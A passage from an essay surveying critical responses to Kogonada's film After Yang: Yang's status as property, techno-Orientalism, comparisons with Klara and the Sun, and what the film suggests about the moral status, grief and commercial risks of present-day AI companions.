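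The essayist acknowledges this gap, writing that Yang does not count in his society "beyond his status as property". Jake and Kyra decide against putting Yang on display but let Cleo study his memories, and he has no say in either decision. Brown is more critical of the arrangement than the essayist. He thinks a man who sees Yang as both a relative and a possession, without feeling much conflict, is more "obliviously inhuman" than Kogonada admits.

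The essay also quotes Jane Hu's "Where the Future Is Asian, and the Asians Are Robots", published in *The New Yorker* in 2022. Hu compares Yang to "a live-in caretaker (or older sibling)", who takes on an outsized role because Mika's parents are often absent. The alternative in brackets matters because a caretaker can expect wages and time off, while a brother can expect to be more than an employee. Yang gets no wages and, until he breaks down, has little of the standing of a son.

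### Yang as an Asian android

The company that built Yang also made him look Chinese. Critics discuss this as techno-Orientalism, the habit in Western fiction of imagining the future as Asian and Asian people as machinelike. In *Technologizing Orientalism* (2015), David Roh, Betsy Huang and Greta Niu define the term to cover both the prejudice that Asians are technologically backward and the opposite one, that they are alarmingly advanced. Their examples include *Blade Runner* and William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*.

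The comparison of Asian people to machines is much older than science fiction films. Chang, drawing on Long T. Bui's book *Model Machines*, traces it to seventeenth-century Europe, where writers contrasted "Oriental" automatons with rational, self-governing Europeans. In nineteenth-century America, white workers who wanted better pay saw Chinese labourers as tireless machines that would replace them. When Japan came to dominate consumer electronics in the 1970s and 1980s, the fear appeared in cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction set in neon-lit, vaguely Asian cities.

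The stereotype therefore credits Asian people with skill and hard work but denies them an inner life, which is what Jake doubts Yang has. Leo Kim makes the connection in Polygon's *After Yang’s director explains how he upends sci-fi’s ‘hollow Asian’ trope* (2022). Kim's "hollow Asian" is an Asian character with no inner life, such as Kyoko, the mute servant robot in *Ex Machina*. He argues that asking what makes someone human has never been neutral, because people haven't asked it about everyone equally.

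The Skinny's *Kogonada and Justin H. Min on After Yang* notes that the people around Yang don't assume he has human emotions, yet they treat his ethnicity as crucial. Of the two, his ethnicity is the one a company plainly made up. In *After Yang Director Kogonada Explores the Inevitability of Alienation*, an interview with Kyle Turner for *W*, Kogonada says he could relate to this, because his own sense of being Asian often seemed constructed from other people's perceptions.

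This makes Yang's good manners hard to interpret. Chang suggests that he is polite, soft-spoken and obedient because his programming reflects how Western customers expect Asians and servants to behave. A viewer who finds him soulful may therefore be admiring traits he was designed to have. Of all the signs of personhood that critics mention, his doubt about whether he is really Chinese is the hardest to explain as a design feature. Visible Magazine's *After Yang, Racial Mirrors and the Adoptive Family* describes his job as that of a "racial mirror", someone in whom an adopted child can see her own race. A company selling such a product would have little reason to want it to wonder whether it was genuine. Kogonada told Polygon that Yang cared about this doubt more than "this Pinocchio question".

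### Does the film escape the trope?

Leo Kim thinks the film shows that Yang is a person. In his reading, Yang looks like a hollow Asian until Jake opens the memory bank and sees how much was there. Kim sees the risk in having a white man look out through an Asian body, since films have often treated Asianness as a costume, but he thinks Jake encounters a complexity he can't penetrate. Kogonada also knew that the plot could become a white-saviour story in which Jake rescues Yang. He reversed it, so that Yang would be "fixing and saving the father".

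Chang reaches the same verdict for nearly the opposite reason. What the memories reveal impresses him less than how little Jake can understand from them. Westerners have long called Asians inscrutable as an insult, but Chang, following the scholar Vivian L. Huang, thinks that staying hard to read can also protect a person from those who want to know him in order to control him. Russ fears Yang because he can't read him. Russ's wall has a "Yellow Peril" poster and an American flag with a slogan saying there is no yellow in it.

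Anna Maitland is only half convinced that it does. In *Subverting Techno-Orientalism and Yellow Peril* (2023), written for a New York University journal, she credits Kogonada with giving his Asian robot feelings and a past. But she objects that the Asian character is still a robot, and that the audience learns his worth through a white man's discovery of it. She would have preferred a film about Mika. She also objects to the kimonos and to Mika's Japanese name in a story about being Chinese, because they blur separate cultures, as other science fiction does. Brown shares her main complaint, and thinks *Blade Runner* let its audience recognise an android's worth without seeing it through "the lenses of the ruling class".

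Kogonada's reversal doesn't fully answer them. Yang is still serving the head of the household when he heals him, and he has to break down before he can do it. Leo Kim criticises films that use Asian characters as instruments for the leads, but then praises Yang's memories as "a healing and liberating tool for Jake". Min offers a better defence. He told Potier that Yang's silences are where he "takes the most agency", because Yang is the one observing and Jake can only see what Yang chose to look at.

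Changhee Kim's *Parasitic yet Affective Posthumanity in Kogonada’s After Yang* (2025) shifts the discussion from Yang's mind to his skin. Kim describes "yellow skin" as both a host that lets in other people's ideas and a boundary that marks whoever is inside it as Asian. When Yang changes from a physical robot into a virtual being, Kim sees an Asian American identity no longer confined to fixed categories. This reading is more hopeful than anything in Maitland, but the freedom it describes is uncomfortable because Yang gains it by losing his body, and what remains of him is data that other people hold.

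The Synapsis essayist acknowledges that several reviewers place the film in the techno-Orientalist tradition, but responds that the film is about healing a body, not a technological takeover. Hu, in the same essay, finds it eerie that Kogonada's future "feels pretty much already here". Her remark makes the peaceful setting a weaker defence against the techno-Orientalist reading, because a well-off family can rely on an Asian carer without any robots or neon.

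Reviewers with a personal stake in the question also disagreed. Mediaversity Reviews' critic, a Chinese national who has spent their adult life in the United States, related to Yang's self-doubt and gave the film full marks for its treatment of race. An Asian critic, in Cinemalogue's *After Yang* (2022), was unmoved by the question of what makes someone Asian and answered that "being of Asian origin" was enough.

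One scene is an exception to Maitland's and Brown's objection that everything about Yang comes through Jake. Mika speaks to Yang in Chinese, which Jake doesn't know, and Kogonada provides no subtitles. Tsai thinks the moment is so intimate that Kogonada withholds it from viewers who don't know Chinese.

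## How have later writers used it to discuss AI companions and moral status?

Later writers have mostly cited *After Yang* as a rare example of a kind film about artificial intelligence. Few have used it to argue about moral status. Philosophers who want an example of a fictional robot companion have tended to choose Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021).

### Grief, rankings and a classroom

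In 2022, WIRED compared the family's grief for Yang with soldiers' attachment to a bomb-disposal robot. The comparison makes the grief more believable, because people evidently grow fond of machines they work with, even ones that don't look human. It gives less support to the idea that Yang has moral status, since soldiers, like children with toys, can miss something that feels nothing.

IndieWire's review praises Kogonada both for refusing to judge "the love that we divert onto material things" and for earnestly suggesting that those things might love us back. The word "divert" suggests slight worry, since it implies that the love was meant for somebody else. The same review calls the film a fable about people who are closer to their technology than to their families.

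In 2023, IndieWire ranked the film ninth on its list of the century's 55 best science fiction films, which has since grown to 65. Christian Zilko wrote there that stories about close relationships with AI once seemed dystopian, but that "the technology's seeming inevitability has created a need for more empathetic art". He thought Kogonada had met that need. Zilko's point is about the films people need, so it would hold even if no machine ever had feelings. But if AI companions are inevitable, their future owners could also use films that are wary of them.

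Two other rankings praise the film but contain little about Yang himself, treating him mainly in terms of his effect on the family. Collider put it 19th among the best dramas of the 2020s so far, and granted that other films had warned about AI "for good reason". Rolling Stone placed it 105th of 150 in its 2024 list of the greatest science fiction films, where Keith Phipps described the loss of Yang as a mirror for how the family sees life and endings.

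Students at Emory University came closer to the question of what anyone owes Yang in short essays they wrote in 2024 for a course on AI and film. One essay, *Yang and Non-Human Relationships*, connects the film with a class discussion of AI rights. The student lists the ways people try to make money from Yang, including the costly diagnostic, the sale of his body for parts and the museum's interest in his memories. The student argues that Mika and Ada value him differently, without the "pressure of equating him to a human", and Ada's reply to Jake supports this.

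The essay ends with the question of whether people should profit from the parts of a being that somebody "had to" buy. The question applies well to Jake, who is uneasy about recycling Yang but bought him refurbished from a shop. Anyone who objects to selling Yang in pieces should also have some objection to selling him whole. A classmate was more struck by the recorder, and thought the film almost distracts its audience from the invasion of privacy by making Yang's memories so appealing. Both are brief coursework and show only that the film has been useful in a classroom.

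NYC Film Spotlight advertised a screening of *After Yang* at the Museum of the Moving Image in New York on November 7, 2026, in an event called "Embodied Technology", with Kogonada and the director Noam Argov due to attend. The listing calls Yang a "beloved companion" but describes the story as Jake's discovery of "the life that has been passing in front of him". Metrograph, a cinema in the same city, had scheduled a Kogonada season to start a day earlier. In *Kogonada*, an interview for the cinema's journal, Daniels (2026) introduces *After Yang* only as one of the independent films Kogonada made before a studio picture. Most of their conversation is about his new film, *zi*, set in Hong Kong. Kogonada says that displacement is "the dominant feeling of the modern world", which would also describe an android who wonders whether he is really Chinese.

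### Klara and the Sun

IndieWire's review called *After Yang* "a perfect complement" to Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is an "Artificial Friend", a solar-powered robot sold as company for teenagers. Josie, a girl with an illness that may kill her, chooses Klara from a shop window, although her mother would prefer a newer model. Yang was bought secondhand, and Klara, though new, is already outdated. Both join families that are already in difficulty, and both pay closer attention to the family members than they receive in return.

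Several reviews of Taika Waititi's film of *Klara and the Sun*, which reached cinemas in October 2026, don't mention *After Yang*, though it would have been an easy comparison. They include SiftPop's *Klara and the Sun (Movie Review)* (2026), Kelly's *Klara and the Sun review* (2026) for RogerEbert.com and Risker's *Klara And The Sun* (2026) for Eye For Film. Critics who looked for a predecessor chose Spielberg's *A.I.* Eggert (2026), in *Klara and the Sun*, wrote that Waititi's film "owes its root programming" to it, and The A.V. Club's *Klara And The Sun review* (2026) compared Jenna Ortega's Klara with Haley Joel Osment's David.

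Still, the reviews of *Klara and the Sun* describe situations very like Yang's. Eggert reports that Klara's maker discontinued her model for being "too humanlike, too empathetic". If no family chooses her, she will go back to the factory, which will break her up to build newer robots. Yang also belongs to a discontinued line, and Quick Fix offers to recycle him. Klara knows what is coming and is afraid of it, but Yang has already stopped working when the salesman makes his offer, so viewers never learn whether it would have frightened him.

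The critics also disagreed about Klara's mind, as others had about Yang's. The A.V. Club found that her ability to think and feel "never really comes into question". Kelly was delighted by her, but wrote that Klara's charm makes it easy to forget she has "no true mind in that head of hers". One critic took a human actor's performance as settling the matter, while the other took the same performance as a pleasant illusion. Viewers of After Yang also have to judge Yang's mind from a human actor's performance, in his case Min's.

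In Waititi's story, Josie's mother also hires a scientist to build an exact copy of Josie to replace her if she dies. In *After Yang*, the family loses an android rather than a person, and finds that a newer one wouldn't be Yang. Yang also befriends a clone of a woman he had lost, and the film never makes clear whether he thought of the second Ada as a replacement for the first.

SiftPop's critic liked Waititi's film, but it confused him. He cared about Klara and Josie's friendship but couldn't tell what he was supposed to learn from it now that AI bots are "even more of a thing" than when the novel appeared. He also noticed that Klara seems good mainly because she "illuminates what's human about everyone". Critics had made similar complaints about Yang, who heals Jake and gets little for it. The SiftPop critic's confusion reflects a change since 2022, when a gentle robot film could pass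 as a fable about an imaginary household. By 2026, some viewers expected to learn something from such a film about products they could buy.

A month later, Popescu (2026), in *Someone made just for you*, surveyed companion robots on screen for New Humanist and was much more suspicious of them. She discussed *Her* as a warning that technology might replace relationships between people, and *Ex Machina* as a film about technology companies that control our data. She found film-makers drawn to "even darker territory" in *M3GAN*, about a murderous doll, and *Companion*, about an android girlfriend who turns violent. If she is right, Zilko's call for more empathetic art hasn't had much effect. She also found Waititi's film too sentimental and thought it played down its more troubling ideas. Kiang had said something similar about Kogonada's film.

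Popescu takes her test for artificial partners from "Be Right Back", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a grieving woman orders an android copy of her dead boyfriend and finds that he is only a mirror, without the contradictions and negative emotions of a real partner. Yang passes half of this test. His secret friendship with Ada made him more than a reflection of what his owners wanted, but in all his scenes with the family he never loses his temper or refuses to do anything. Popescu similarly describes the robot carer in the BBC comedy *Ann Droid* as compassionate and loyal, with no sign of the fatigue or frustration that come with caring, though people would worry about a human carer who never showed either.

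### Few philosophers have used Yang

Few philosophers writing about moral status seem to have used Yang as an example, and the same is true of researchers on AI welfare, who study whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to respect. The philosopher Stenseke used Ishiguro's Klara to discuss the morality of artificial friends, and a March 2026 paper on moral standing also uses her. Film scholars and writers in the health humanities have studied Yang more closely, but mainly for what he shows about race, memory and care.

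Scholars interested in Yang sometimes prefer to study the earlier version of him, in Weinstein's short story, instead of the film. *Care Technologies as a Relational Practice* (Kiczkowski, 2025) analyses the story alongside *Sentient*, a comic by Jeff Lemire and Gabriel Walta. Its title describes care as something that happens between people and machines, an approach the Synapsis essay also took to the film. The story doesn't have the film's memory bank, so a critic has little besides the relationship to analyse.

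Klara has practical advantages over Yang as an example for philosophers. She tells her own story, so readers can follow her reasoning and spot its errors, such as her belief that the sun is a god who can cure Josie. She also keeps working and making choices, including risky ones for someone else's benefit. Yang is silent for most of his film, and his long speeches appear only in other people's memories. Still, Klara's narration doesn't prove that she has a mind. Risker wonders whether she is a reliable narrator and decides that it may not matter. That is reasonable when reading a story, but her reliability would matter to someone deciding whether to send her back to the factory.

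Yang would be a better case than Klara for some questions, such as what people owe to a being that has stopped working and may never start again. Jake watches private recordings that Yang never offered to show him, then lets Cleo study them. If Yang was an appliance, Jake has only checked its files, but if he was a person, this resembles reading a dead man's diary and giving it to an archive. Many people would accept that only with some care about what the dead man would have wanted.

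Another is how to act without knowing whether an AI is conscious. Jake never gets proof that Yang was, but the family gives up almost nothing by keeping his body out of a display case. A modest chance that Yang matters for his own sake is enough to justify that small sacrifice. It wouldn't obviously justify a large one, such as giving up the tea shop to keep him running for decades, but Jake never faces that choice because nobody can repair Yang.

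### Yang and present-day AI companions

Most AI companions today are chatbots, and Yang is hard to compare with them. He has one body and one memory bank, so it is clear who has died when he breaks down. A chatbot has no body, and a single model can talk to many people at once, as Samantha does in *Her*. If a company retires that model, it's hard to say whether one being has ended, or thousands, or none. This problem doesn't arise in *After Yang*, because the film's questions about Yang assume he is a single individual.

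Yang's private life is a bigger difference between him and an ordinary companion chatbot. The chatbot has little opportunity for anything like his friendship with Ada, because it replies when its user writes, and attention to that user is the service it provides. It may remember a birthday or a dead parent, but its designers had good reason to make it do so. The sympathy that viewers feel for Yang because of his memory bank therefore doesn't carry over to chatbots. Chatbots may still have moral status, but anyone who thinks they do needs other evidence.

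The film's portrayal of mourning applies much better to real AI companions. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its talking robot for children, would soon stop working because it depended on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to children who thought of Moxie as a friend. Mika's situation is nearly the same, including the failed business, and people could see that the children were upset without a theory of machine consciousness. Kyra's suggestion that Mika might learn something from grieving would have been as sensible in those homes, and as hard to act on.

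Yang is also a product, and the film gives more reason to be cautious about that than its mood suggests. He recorded a family, including a small child, and the recordings are so lovely that it's easy to forget that Jake and Kyra never agreed to them. Conversations with today's companion apps usually pass through a company's computers, and they may interest the company more than Yang's images of things like light on a porch would. Ishiguro, as Popescu reports, has said that Klara is conditioned to offer love unconditionally. A company that could sell such love would have a strong hold over its customers, but Kogonada shows very little of this, and Brothers & Sisters appears mostly through its name and a repair bill.

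Kyra says that the family has relied on Yang too much. Her complaint holds even if he wasn't a person, because she and Jake still left much of their daughter's childhood to a machine. If he was a person, they left it to someone who was never paid and couldn't quit. Sympathy for Yang makes that possibility worse, so a viewer who comes to love him has more reason to be wary of buying an android like him.
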